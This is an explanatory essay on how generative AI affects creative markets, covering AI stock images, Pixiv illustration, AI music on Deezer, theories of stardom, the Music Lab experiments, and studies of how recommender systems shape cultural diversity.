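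The number of active sellers rose by 88 per cent, but the number who did not use AI fell by 23 per cent. The number of new images rose by 78 per cent, even though sellers produced about 800 fewer non-AI images a month. Total sales rose by 39 per cent, while sales of non-AI images fell substantially. Because the supply of images grew faster than sales, any one image was less likely to sell.

This is clearer evidence of crowd-out than the study of books offers, because the closed markets give some idea of what would have happened without AI. Every image also had the same price, so sellers of AI images could not attract buyers by charging less. Buyers bought AI images knowing they were AI-generated.

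Variety rose by 28 to 35 per cent, depending on the measure, even though AI works tend to resemble one another. The site still had its human images, and the AI images added subjects and styles that it lacked, as in the early part of the curve that Nguyen and colleagues described. Low production costs can also make it worthwhile to supply a picture that only a few people want.

The same study gives a reason to doubt that this will last. In small, niche markets, where AI expanded choice the most, almost all production shifted to AI. Someone looking for an unusual subject may now find many more pictures than before, nearly all made with a few image generators. Human sellers fared better in markets for pictures of people, where sellers need a signed release from anyone whose likeness appears. Goldberg and Lam think buyers may use that requirement to tell human-made images from AI ones.

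### Anime and manga art

People post pictures on Pixiv, the largest site for anime- and manga-style art, for attention as well as money. In October 2022, Anlatan launched the NovelAI image generator, which was unusually good at this style. By November, about 22 per cent of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, but only 4 per cent of new comics were. Characters in a comic have to look the same from one panel to the next, and the generator could not reliably draw the same character twice.

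Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, used this difference to estimate the effect of the launch by comparing established illustrators with established comic artists until March 2023. Illustrators' uploads fell by about 10 per cent relative to those of comic artists, and by about 14 per cent for illustrators who mostly linked to sites where they sold their work.

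The most productive 1 per cent of illustrators cut their uploads by about 15 per cent, but the less productive half increased theirs by about 7 per cent. Kim and colleagues speculate that some of the less productive illustrators used AI for sketches or small details. This pattern helps explain the larger falls, of 21 to 38 per cent, found in two earlier studies of photographers and artists whom websites had selected or featured.

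The most likely cause is a loss of attention. Pixiv users bookmark pictures they want to keep, and new bookmarks per illustration fell by about 30 per cent relative to comics. Bookmarks fell most for franchises that had received the most AI pictures. Uploads also fell most for those franchises, though the evidence for this is weaker ($p = 0.075$). Some of the 30 per cent may come from viewers who moved from illustrations to comics, whom the comparison would count twice, as a loss for illustrations and a gain for comics.

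Most people making AI pictures were newcomers. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of established artists switched mainly to AI. New illustrators who used it uploaded about 15 pictures a month, ten times as many as established artists. Viewers therefore had far more pictures to look through, and established artists could not match the newcomers' output.

The 15 per cent of illustrators most exposed to AI changed what they drew. They used fewer of the descriptive tags common on AI pictures and began to draw characters from more franchises. An artist who had drawn only *Pokémon* might add *Naruto*. Competition from AI may make the remaining human work more varied in some respects, as people move away from subjects the software already covers. The changes were small, however. Tags heavily used on AI pictures fell from about 20 per cent of these illustrators' tags to about 18 per cent.

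### Many songs, few listeners

Deezer, a French streaming service, publishes the most detailed figures on AI-generated music. They cover only tracks that its detection software identifies as fully AI-generated, so they exclude songs a musician wrote with some help from AI. The earlier figures below come from ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms* and two Music In Africa reports, *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* and *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*. The latest come from a Deezer press release, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

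| Date | AI-generated tracks per day | Share of daily uploads |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days |

News reports often leave out the qualification in the last row. AI tracks first passed half of uploads on the busiest days of June 2026, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*, and may still be a minority on ordinary days. The worldwide share is similar. Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026) reports that almost 40 per cent of the music released in July 2026 used AI.

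Hardly anyone listens to these tracks. They receive between 1 and 3 per cent of streams on Deezer, and up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, meaning that plays were faked to collect royalties. If that rate still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks makes up between 0.15 and 0.45 per cent of all streams. Listening has still grown, since the tracks received only about 0.5 per cent of streams in November 2025, including the fraudulent ones.

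Deezer keeps the number down through its policies. It leaves AI tracks out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, and has labelled them since June 2025. In July 2026 it said it would delete AI tracks that people had used for fraud or that nobody had played for six months. It also plans to let users hide AI music from search results by the end of 2026. More people would probably listen to AI tracks on a service that recommended them like any others.

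Comparing uploads with streams also makes AI music look less popular than it is. Uploads are all new, whereas people stream songs from every decade, and most new songs by human musicians find few listeners too. A fairer measure would be AI tracks' share of streams of newly released songs, which Deezer does not report.

Playlist data suggest that AI music reaches more listeners than the streaming figures imply. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that more than 53,000 people joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, and that 57 per cent of them already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a survey, 74 per cent of streaming users thought they had none. One track among hundreds is little exposure, but many of these listeners had evidently not noticed it.

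Nobody has yet measured musicians' output the way Kim and colleagues measured illustrators' output, so we don't know whether musicians are recording less. A study by CISAC, the confederation of authors' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy, in which Deezer took part, estimates that nearly 25 per cent of creators' revenue will be at risk by 2028. That study forecasts income and doesn't measure how much musicians record.

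### Why the studies disagree about crowd-out

Human-made images declined when AI arrived, but established authors kept publishing. One reason for the difference is that the studies define displacement differently. Reimers and Waldfogel checked whether authors published less than before, after allowing for their career stage. They had no comparison group of authors unaffected by AI, so they can't tell whether these authors would have published even more without AI. Goldberg and Lam, and Kim and colleagues, measured the decline relative to comparison groups.

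How the studies count AI-assisted work does not fully explain the difference between their results for books and for Pixiv. Reimers and Waldfogel's count of releases includes books that established authors wrote with AI, which account for the rise in output, but the number of books written without AI held steady. On Pixiv, excluding AI posts made the decline slightly larger, at 11 per cent.

Stock images are also easier to replace than novels. A journalist who needs a picture of a woman at a petrol pump can use any suitable one, so an AI image can replace a photograph completely, but readers of novels often follow particular authors and series. The AI books of 2023 to 2025 were also much less popular than human ones, while buyers of stock images took to AI images quickly. If the popularity gap for books keeps shrinking, the book market may become more like the image market.

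Novelists may also take longer to respond. An illustrator can post less the month after bookmarks fall, but a novelist who has already spent a year on a book will probably finish it, so income could fall well before output does. The decline in revenue that Chakrabarty and colleagues found would be an early sign of this, if AI caused it.

Finally, an average over all creators is a poor measure of what happens to those who make a living from their work. On Pixiv, the most productive illustrators had the biggest losses, which the many occasional illustrators partly offset. Reimers and Waldfogel's average could hide a similar pattern, because most authors publish few books and sell few copies. If a hundred full-time novelists gave up and a hundred hobbyists each wrote one more book, readers might notice the difference, but the number of releases would barely change.

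### Could competition remove people from culture altogether?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) goes much further and argues that people could lose their influence over culture, along with the economy and the state, through ordinary competition and without any AI system seizing power. Until now, culture has depended on people at every stage. People write songs, decide which ones to sing and teach them to others. A practice that badly harmed its followers was likely to die out, because it couldn't survive without them. This dependence kept culture roughly compatible with human needs without anyone planning it.

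AI could gradually remove culture's dependence on people. If AI can make stories and songs more cheaply and fit them to each person's tastes, a studio that uses it will tend to beat one that refuses. Audiences will mostly choose whatever they enjoy more. If AI systems also select what people see and supply much of the conversation about it, ideas could spread because they suit those systems, whether or not they are good for people. Each of these choices might be sensible for the person making it. Kulveit and colleagues add that people's losses of influence over the economy, politics and culture would reinforce one another.

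The entry model is a useful way to test the part of this argument that concerns production. A person goes on creating if

$$r + g \geq c$$

where $r$ is the income they expect from a work, $g$ is what the enjoyment and recognition are worth to them, and $c$ is the cost of their time. Suppose that a novel costs its author \$15,000 worth of time, and that the pleasure of writing it is worth \$5,000. The author needs to earn at least \$10,000. If AI triples the number of novels while total spending rises by half, average revenue per novel halves. An author who used to earn \$16,000 now earns \$8,000 and stops. Another author, who enjoys writing enough to value it at \$16,000, would carry on without earning anything.

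If AI works were perfect substitutes for human ones and cost almost nothing to make, people would keep releasing new works until the average one earned almost nothing. Even then, some people would still create, either because their audience would pay more for work they had made themselves or because they create for its own sake. On Pixiv, only about 2 per cent of established illustrators posted mainly to sell their work, and the less productive half posted more after AI arrived.

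Kulveit and colleagues could reply that such people would have little influence. A story that nobody reads doesn't shape culture, even if its author enjoyed writing it. Recognition is also part of $g$, and the fall in bookmarks on Pixiv shows that AI can reduce it. Their argument therefore depends more on how much of the audience human creators keep than on how many people still create. AI's share varies widely between markets. AI works account for almost all production in some niche markets for stock images, about a fifth of sales in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample of self-published novels, and well under 1 per cent of genuine listening on Deezer.

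A preference for human work could protect creators, and surveys show signs of one. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a survey by the entertainment data company Luminate, in which listeners' interest in AI music declined even as more of it appeared. In Deezer's latest survey, 41 per cent of streaming users said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music. But people can act on this preference only if they know what they are hearing. In a blind test for an earlier Deezer survey, 97 per cent of people could not tell two AI songs from a human one.

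Labels would help only where buyers care who made a work. On the stock image site, every AI image had a label, and buyers still chose AI images in large numbers, since a company illustrating a brochure has little interest in who made the picture. A fan who wants to follow a singer's career has more reason to care. The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* is therefore most convincing for functional works such as stock pictures, background music and perhaps some formulaic fiction. It is much less convincing for works that people value partly because of who made them, unless people come to value AI performers and authors in the same way.

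The fraudulent streams on Deezer are a small example of what Kulveit and colleagues worry about in *Gradual Disempowerment*, because software made the songs and most of the plays had no real listener. But the scheme depends on royalties paid for by human subscribers, and Deezer withholds payment when it detects the fraud. In all of these markets, people still supply the money and can refuse to spend it. The paper would be right about culture as a whole only if people lost that power or stopped wanting to use it.

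## Why attention gathers on a few works

A work can change people's tastes only if they come across it, and most people come across the same small selection. A few songs, books and films had most of the audience long before AI. Economists have two classic explanations for this, and they lead to different predictions about a market where new works cost almost nothing to make.

### One singer for everyone

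Before recording, a singer could perform only for the people in the room. Listeners in the next town had to hear someone else, so average singers had audiences too. Sherwin Rosen argued in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) that cheap copying lets everyone listen to the best singer, so a small lead in talent becomes a large lead in income.

Suppose each listener would pay ten cents more to hear one singer than to hear her closest rival. If each fills a 500-seat hall, she earns \$50 a night more than he does. Now suppose both sell recordings that cost nothing to copy, and a million people each want one. Even if her rival cuts his price almost to zero, she can charge ten cents more and keep every customer, so she earns \$100,000 and he earns nothing.

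A singer's popularity and earnings depend on how much better she is than her rivals. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, points out that if several singers are equally good, competition forces the winner to sell at cost, so she earns little despite her popularity. If she is far better than anyone else, she may make more money by charging a high price to fewer people. Perri (2012), in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, also doubts that small differences in quality must produce large differences in earnings.

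Streaming removes most of this price competition. Subscribers pay the same monthly fee whatever they play, so the second-best singer can't attract them by being cheaper. That makes it easier for the best singer to take the whole audience, as long as people agree on who is best.

### Stars without a difference in talent

Moshe Adler proposed in 1985 that a star need not be more talented than other artists. People enjoy music more when they know more about it, and they learn about it by listening, talking to friends and reading about the artist. Talking and reading are easier when the artist is popular, because more people can discuss the artist and more magazines cover them. So a listener choosing between two equally good singers does better to pick the one other people already follow.

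If a thousand listeners each pick one of ten equally good singers at random, the most popular singer will probably have around 115 followers instead of the average of 100. The next listener is then slightly more likely to have friends who know her, and so more likely to choose her. Her lead grows, and some of the other singers' followers switch to her. If everyone started again, a different singer would probably win.

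A rival can't easily catch up by charging less, since a lower price doesn't give listeners more people to talk to. Listeners may also come to think the star deserves her success. They know her songs well, so an equally good singer they don't know seems worse.

Adler describes some evidence that luck can launch a career. Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours studied the Queen Elizabeth piano competition, where pianists play in a random order. The order affected who did well, and those who did well had more success afterwards. It is less clear why they had more success. Concertgoers may have wanted to hear the pianist everyone else was hearing, as Adler suggests, or they may have trusted the jury.

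Differences between genres fit Adler's theory loosely. Luminate's *Why Country Music’s Top Stars Loom Larger Than in Other Genres* (2026) compares the 1,000 most-streamed artists in the United States in each of six genres. Concentration, measured by the Gini coefficient, was 0.79 for country and 0.54 for electronic and dance music. It tended to be lower in genres whose listeners said they were the first of their friends to discover new artists. Such listeners have less use for a star that everyone knows. But six genres is a small sample, and rock doesn't fit the pattern well. Country fans also rely heavily on radio, which could concentrate their listening regardless of what they want from music.

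### The same songs in eight worlds

History happens only once, so it is hard to tell whether a hit was better than its rivals or just luckier. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran the same market several times to address this. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 people, mostly American teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

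A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers measured each song's quality by this group's downloads. They divided everyone else at random among eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, where participants could also see how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads.

In the first of two experiments, each participant saw the songs in a random order on a grid. In the second, participants in the eight worlds saw a single list with the most popular songs at the top.

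In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that chose independently. They were also harder to predict, because a song's share of downloads varied a lot from one world to another. Some variation would occur by chance, so Salganik and colleagues repeatedly split the independent group into random halves and measured how much the halves differed. The worlds differed from each other more than the halves did. Inequality and unpredictability were both greater in the second experiment.

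Quality still made a difference, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later wrote in *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?* that "Lockdown" by 52metro ranked 26th for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the top five for quality had only a 50 per cent chance of finishing in the top five for downloads.

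A few early visitors could have this much influence because download counts were small. In the first experiment, the average song had only about 17 downloads per world by the end. But the result does not seem limited to teenagers. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports similar results from a third experiment with 2,930 participants, most of them older.

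The comparison between the first two experiments is less reliable. Sorting the songs made their popularity more obvious, but it also put the popular ones at the top, where people would see them first. A song there may get more clicks even if nobody cares what others think. The share of women among participants also rose from 36 to 74 per cent between the experiments.

Music Lab is strong evidence against the idea that talent alone decides who becomes a star, but it doesn't show that Adler was right about the reason. Participants chose alone and couldn't discuss the songs on the site, so they may have used the download counts as a guide to what was worth hearing. Salganik and Watts recognise both motives and note that either one makes popular works more popular. The difference matters if searching gets easier, because people who follow the crowd to save time would have less reason to do so,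 while people who want something to talk about with their friends would still want the same songs as their friends.

### The long tail

In 2004 Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired* magazine, predicted that online services would shift demand from hits towards the "long tail", the huge number of works that each have a small audience. A record shop has limited space and must stock what sells, but an online service can offer almost everything.

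Luminate's *Year-End Music Report* (2025) shows how about 5.1 trillion audio streams worldwide were distributed across 253 million tracks. The 49.4 per cent in the table is Luminate's figure. The other shares are ranges calculated from the number of tracks in each band and the fewest and most streams each track could have had.

| Streams per track in 2025 | Number of tracks | Share of all streams |
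|---|---|---|
| More than 50 million | 12,300 | 19–40% |
| 1 million to 50 million | 541,000 | 49.4% |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 28.8 million | 11–31% |
| Up to 1,000 | 223.8 million | Under 1% |

The top two bands by stream count contain about 0.2 per cent of all tracks and received at least two thirds of the streams. Another 120.5 million tracks had ten streams or fewer, including about 55 million that had none. Together, these tracks had at most 652 million streams, while "Die With A Smile" by Lady Gaga and Bruno Mars had 2.86 billion.

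Anderson was right that people would use a larger catalogue than any shop could hold. The 28.8 million tracks in the third band accounted for at least a tenth of all listening. Songs released before 2020 also accounted for 52 per cent of streams among the 500,000 most-streamed tracks in the United States. But much of the old music that people play was popular when it first came out, so availability helped old hits as well as obscure songs. Fleetwood Mac's "Dreams", from 1977, ranked 28th in the country in 2025.

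Rosen and Adler were right that a small minority of works would still dominate even with unlimited space. The figures can't show whose explanation is better, since both predict a distribution like this. Like any chart totals, they also don't measure how much choices differ from person to person.

The music streaming catalogue grew by 37.9 million tracks in 2025, and tracks with 100 streams or fewer accounted for 86 per cent of that growth. Because AI uploads are rising quickly, the number of unplayed tracks will probably keep growing. This raises the Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly streams are spread across tracks, even if people's listening doesn't change.

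### When new works cost almost nothing

Listeners don't get more time when the catalogue grows. Suppose someone tries ten unfamiliar songs a month and would love one in every hundred. Each month, she has about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one she loves. If AI makes the catalogue ten times larger without adding any songs she would love, her chance falls to about 1 per cent. She may well give up and return to artists she already knows. A lot of unappealing AI music could therefore help established stars. If she were as likely to love the AI songs as the human ones, her chance would stay at about 10 per cent, and better search tools could raise it.

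In Rosen's theory, the effect of very good AI music would depend on how close it came to the best human performer. The singer in the earlier example sells a million recordings for ten cents more than her rival can charge. If an AI act narrows that gap to two cents, she can keep her whole audience, but her income falls from \$100,000 to \$20,000. On a streaming service, where artists' income depends on plays, she would lose little until listeners preferred the AI act, and then she could lose almost everything. In either case, attention would still gather on one performer.

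In Adler's theory, another million good songs would make little difference, because there were already more talented artists than people could get to know in common. An AI act could become a star, but only by gaining the kind of shared following that human stars have.

Songs made to order for one person are a greater threat to stars under both theories. Rosen's argument depends on songs being much cheaper to copy than to make. If software can write a song for a single listener as cheaply as a service can stream an existing one, people no longer need to share the best singer, because each can have something closer to their own taste.

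Adler's theory suggests that people would give something up by doing this, because nobody else would know the song. Suppose that a listener rates a star's music at 6 and her personal songs at 8, and that sharing the star with all her friends is worth another 4. If a share $s$ of her friends follow the star, she will too as long as

$$6 + 4s > 8$$

Listeners have a reason to stay with a star as long as more than half of them do. If more than half leave, the rest will want to leave too, and each departure makes the star less worth knowing. Stars could keep their audiences for years while personalized songs improved, then lose them quickly. Music for sleeping or studying would probably change first, since people rarely discuss it.

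### AI acts in the charts

The AI acts that have reached the charts so far are more like ordinary pop stars than personal songwriters, because they have names and followers, and everyone hears the same songs. In 2025 Xania Monet, a singer created with AI by the Mississippi poet Telisha Jones, became the first AI-generated artist on a Billboard radio chart, reaching the top 30 for adult R&B. Of the AI acts that Luminate examined, only Xania Monet ranked in the top 3 per cent of artists in the United States.

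Some of the chart positions are less impressive than they sound. In November 2025 the AI act Breaking Rust topped Billboard's chart of country song downloads with "Walk My Walk", but it took only about 2,500 sales to do so because few people still buy downloads. The number one in the same week of 2020 sold 11,100 copies.

The most successful AI-assisted or AI-generated track in the first 24 weeks of 2026 was "Papaoutai (Afro Soul)", by Chill77, Unjaps and Mikeeysmind. According to Luminate's *Midyear Report* (2026), it had about 228 million streams and ranked 282nd in the world. The second most successful ranked 2,185th, and the next three all ranked below 8,000th. In the United States, the most popular AI-generated track, Breaking Rust's "Livin' on Borrowed Time", ranked 4,304th.

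These results don't decide between the theories. Rosen would say the songs aren't yet good enough, and Adler would say too few people know the acts. "Papaoutai" fits Adler's theory quite well, since it is a new version of a 2013 hit by the Belgian singer Stromae and many listeners already knew the song. On the other hand, publicity didn't make Breaking Rust a star. Listeners may also dislike the idea of AI music. In a survey reported by Luminate, 44 per cent said they would be less interested in music if they knew generative AI had produced it.

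A new version of Music Lab could test these explanations. Researchers could choose AI and human songs that people rated equally highly without knowing who made them, then tell only some participants which songs were made by AI. They could also let some groups of friends discuss the music. If Adler is right, those groups should settle on fewer songs than groups that don't talk, and different groups should settle on different songs. If people follow popularity mainly to save time, a good search tool should spread their listening across more songs whether or not they talk.

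If listeners are retreating to known names, established artists should have a growing share of listening. There is a hint of this in the United States, where streams of music no more than 18 months old fell by 1.6 per cent in 2025 while total streaming rose. But streams of new music also fell in 2021, before generative AI was widespread, and 2024 had been an unusually strong year for new pop. There is also no clear sign that listening is concentrating on fewer tracks. The number of tracks with at least 10 million streams worldwide rose by about 11 per cent in 2025, roughly in line with the 9.6 per cent rise in total streams.

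A move to personal songs would be harder to detect. If an app makes a song for one listener and never releases it, the song won't appear in streaming data. The charts could look much as they do now even if people spent less time listening to the songs on them.

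## Whether recommenders make people consume the same things

Unlike a chart, which shows everyone the same popular works, a recommender gives each person their own list. Chris Anderson, who predicted the long tail, expected these lists to lead people away from hits and towards works they didn't know. In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) argued that the most common kind of recommender could instead steer people towards hits, because it relies on records of what others have chosen.

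### How other people's choices become a recommendation

Collaborative filtering means recommending works that similar people have chosen. The software starts with a record of who played or bought what. Suppose Ann has played song A three times and song B once. Ben has played A twice, B twice and C once, and Cal has played only C and D. The software works out how similar the listeners are, often by treating their play counts as lists of numbers and calculating the cosine similarity. Ann and Ben score 0.84, while Ann and Cal score 0 because they have no songs in common. The software then ranks the songs that people like Ann have played, leaving out any she has already played. Ben is the only similar listener, so it recommends song C. If Ann plays it, the record changes, and so do later recommendations for Ann, Ben and anyone who resembles them.

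Online shops often compare products instead of customers, which produces recommendations like "people who bought this also bought that". Neither method uses the sound of a song. If someone uploads song E and nobody plays it, the software has no basis for recommending it to Ann, however much she would enjoy it. A popular song is likely to appear in the records of people like Ann, so the software recommends it more often and it gains still more plays.

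Fleder and Hosanagar use a model with two songs to show how far this can go. Suppose that a share $p$ of listeners would choose song A on their own, and the rest would choose song B. The software always recommends the song with more plays so far, and each listener accepts the recommendation with probability $r$. While song A is ahead, its share of new plays is

$$p(1-r) + r$$

and while it is behind, its share is only $p(1-r)$. If 70 per cent of listeners would choose A and they accept half of all recommendations, A gets 85 per cent of new plays when it leads and 35 per cent when it trails. Early luck can decide which of these lasts. In about 27 per cent of runs, song B gets ahead and stays there with 65 per cent of the plays, although most people would have chosen A. Download counts had a similar effect in Music Lab.

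When B wins, the market splits 65–35, which is slightly more even than the 70–30 split without recommendations. But A wins more often, and the split is then 85–15, which is much less even, so concentration rises on average.

For a more realistic test, Fleder and Hosanagar simulated 50 people and 50 products. They placed both on a two-dimensional map, where people preferred the products nearest to them. Each person at first knew about only some of the products, mostly mainstream ones. A recommendation made the person permanently aware of a product and more likely to buy it on that occasion. The table gives the average results of 1,000 runs.

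| What people saw | Gini coefficient of sales |
|---|---|
| No recommendations | 0.72 |
| Ordinary collaborative filtering | 0.81 |
| Collaborative filtering with popularity discounted | 0.74 |
| The five best-selling products | 0.85 |
| The worst-selling product | 0.45 |

The discounted version divides a product's sales among similar customers by its total sales, so that the software doesn't keep recommending things everybody knows. Even so, sales became slightly more concentrated on average. People also bought a wider range of products, an average of 1.83 different ones instead of 1.67. Both happened because people were discovering products that were new to them but that others had already bought.

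Most of the effect came from people's tendency to buy whatever the software recommended. When recommendations only made people aware of a product, ordinary collaborative filtering raised the Gini coefficient by just 1.4 per cent, and the discounted version lowered it by the same amount. A simulation can't show how strong that tendency is in real life.

### A shop and a podcast service

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) reports a two-week trial in August 2013 on the Canadian website of a large North American retailer. The trial covered 1,138,238 visitors and 82,290 products. About three quarters of the visitors saw no recommendations. The others saw a panel of products from a collaborative filter, which used records of either what people had viewed or what they had bought.

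Purchases were more concentrated in both groups that saw recommendations. Lee and Hosanagar measured how evenly sales of films, music and books were spread across subcategories such as film genres. The Gini coefficient, which is higher when sales are more concentrated, was 0.846 without recommendations, 0.902 with recommendations based on purchase records and 0.853 with those based on viewing records. The increase to 0.853 could easily be due to chance. When they counted individual products instead of subcategories, they found greater concentration in all sixteen of the retailer's main categories.

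The effect on individual diversity was unclear because most buyers bought only one item in the two weeks. Among film buyers, individual diversity rose while sales became more concentrated. People who saw recommendations based on purchase records bought films from more genres, but so many chose comedies that the leading genre's share was 11 percentage points higher than in the group without recommendations. Only 993 people in the trial bought films, so this result is less certain than the overall one.

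Less popular products sold more with recommendations than without them, but popular products gained more. If a niche film goes from 10 sales to 11 while a hit goes from 100 to 120, the niche film's share of sales falls from 9.1 to 8.4 per cent, although its maker earns more. On a streaming service that divides a fixed pool of royalties according to plays, the maker would earn less.

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, found almost the reverse on Spotify. Their trial ran for two weeks in April and May 2019 and covered 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. Each saw a row of ten recommended podcasts. About half saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age group, gender and country. The rest saw podcasts a neural network picked based on their music listening and similar personal details.

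The personal recommendations raised podcast streams per user by 28.90 per cent. Individual diversity fell by 11.51 per cent, measured by the Shannon entropy of each person's listening across thirteen categories such as comedy and true crime. But between-person diversity, or how much listeners differed from one another in their mix of categories, rose by 5.96 per cent.

Individual diversity fell only among people who played at least one podcast. Across everyone in the trial, average entropy rose by 21.16 per cent, because personal recommendations led more people to start listening and people who play nothing have an entropy of zero. The extra listeners could also have lowered the average among listeners, if many of them tried just one podcast. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened whichever list they saw, and found nearly the same fall, 11.29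 per cent.

### Compared with what?

Holtz and colleagues attribute the conflict between the trials to differences in algorithm, setting and measure. The trials also used different comparison groups, which may explain the conflict as much as any of those differences. The retailer's comparison group saw no recommendations, whereas Spotify's saw a list of popular podcasts.

Suppose that two of six listeners like jazz, two like folk and two like metal. Without recommendations, each finds a different song, so they play six songs in total. A personal recommender shows each listener the best-known song in their genre, which reduces the total to three. A chart leads all six to the same song. Personal recommendations therefore halve the number of songs compared with no recommendations, but triple it compared with a chart. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, sales were likewise most concentrated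 with a best-seller list, less concentrated with personal recommendations and least concentrated with no recommendations.

Lee and Hosanagar measured how concentrated sales were, while the main Spotify result is about how much listeners differed. This difference matters less than it may seem, because Holtz and colleagues also measured concentration. Spotify's personal recommendations reduced it too, lowering the Gini coefficient for the 1,000 most popular podcasts from 0.692 to 0.642.

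The algorithms may explain more, especially for individual diversity. The retailer's software updated its comparisons every three days as new records came in, so early successes could build on themselves. Spotify's lists stayed the same throughout the trial, which prevented this feedback. The content of the lists probably mattered too. A list of popular podcasts is likely to mix comedy, news and crime, while a listener's personal list may include several podcasts on the same subject.

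The more relevant comparison depends on how people found things before. Someone who used to listen to whatever was on the radio may now have less in common with other listeners, because a recommender's selection is more personal than the popular one it replaced, while someone who used to browse in record shops or ask friends may have more in common with them.

*Changing Their Tune* (Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg, 2018) found that people who took up music streaming played more music, and more varied music, than before. The increase shrank over time but was still substantial after six months. Streaming also gave these listeners a huge catalogue at no extra cost per song, so it is hard to say how much the recommendations contributed. Listeners could also have become more alike even as each one played more varied music.

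### Years of recommendations

A recommender could have larger effects over years than over two weeks. The differences between the groups on Spotify shrank quickly after the trial, which suggests the recommendations changed what people played but had little effect on their tastes. Comparisons from late May onwards are less informative, because Spotify then gave everyone the personal recommendations.

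Trials can also miss what happens when everybody uses the same recommender. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) points out that the comparison group is never completely isolated, because the choices of people who see recommendations affect others too. If recommendations make a song popular, people in the comparison group may hear it from friends. The retailer's trial has the reverse problem. The software learned from the whole website, where most visitors saw no recommendations during the trial, so the records were largely free of the software's own influence, which they wouldn't be if everyone saw its recommendations all the time.

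Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 people with fixed tastes repeatedly choosing from a growing collection of items. When the recommendation software learned from their choices only once, their behaviour became slightly more alike for a while, but the effect then faded. When the software learned again after every round, their behaviour became more alike than it would have been with perfect recommendations, and the gap widened over time.

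Chaney and colleagues compared the results with perfect recommendations because some similarity is desirable. Two people who love jazz should end up with some of the same records. But in the simulation, the similarity beyond what perfect recommendations would produce brought no extra enjoyment. The people whose choices became most like those of similar users also tended to enjoy their choices least.

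This happens because the software counts every choice as evidence of taste, even when someone played a song only because it was at the top of the list. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues weighted the recorded choices differently to account for the recommender's influence. People's choices then became less alike, and people enjoyed them more.

The strength of the effect depends on how much an item's position on the list influences people's choices. In the model, someone will choose the tenth item over the first only if they like it more than 6.3 times as much. Chaney and colleagues based this weighting on research into clicks and got similar results with other formulas. Still, people choosing a film may look further down a list than people clicking on links.

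### When people don't know what they will like

In Chaney and colleagues' model, people know very well how much they would enjoy each item. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, assume instead that people are unsure and learn by trying things. Someone who enjoys a spy thriller will expect to enjoy another, and be surer about that second thriller than about a musical.

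Suppose four films are arranged in a circle, with similar films next to each other. A viewer expects to value each at 0, then watches one and values it at 0.5. With the settings from Aridor and colleagues' example, she now expects to value its two neighbours at 0.25 and the film opposite at 0.125, so she picks a neighbour next. If she had valued the first film at −0.5, she would expect the opposite film to be better than the neighbours. But she would be less sure about it than about the neighbours, so if she dislikes risk enough, she would watch another film like the one she disliked.

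In this model, people narrow their own choices even without a recommender. They start with different expectations, so they settle on different kinds of film and their choices overlap little. A recommender gives all of them the same information about which films people generally enjoy. Each viewer then has a reason to try something unfamiliar, but many of them try the same things. Each person's viewing becomes more varied while the differences between people shrink, as seemed to happen among the retailer's film buyers. Aridor and colleagues designed the model to explain a 2014 finding by Tien Nguyen and colleagues that film viewers' choices narrowed over time even when they didn't follow recommendations.

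People may be better off for becoming more alike in this way. Viewers in the model enjoyed their films more with recommendations. Without them, viewers had less in common than if they had known exactly what they would like. But recommendations made viewers more alike than perfect knowledge would have, probably because the recommender in the model has information about what people generally enjoy but not about what is special to each viewer's taste.

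A recommender might put people in filter bubbles, where they see only what suits them, or make everybody see the same things. Anwar and colleagues argue that reducing one of these effects need not increase the other. They measure the filter bubble effect as between-person diversity divided by individual diversity. If these are 4 and 2, the ratio is 2. It falls to 1 if between-person diversity drops to 2 because people have become more alike, or if individual diversity rises to 4 because each person has broader habits.

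In simulations by Anwar and colleagues, ordinary recommenders based on past choices lowered the ratio only by making people's choices more alike. The researchers then tried a recommender that showed the most popular items in every genre, which also made people's choices more alike but broadened each person's range. Another design, which favoured niche items, aimed to increase both the differences between people and the variety in each person's choices.

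Companies may have commercial reasons to use such designs. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, discounting popularity could raise sales by helping people find products closer to their tastes. Holtz and colleagues describe research by Anderson and others which found that Spotify users with more varied listening were less likely to leave the service. That research was observational, so these users may have stayed because they like music more, not because their listening was varied.

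### When a platform also makes the works

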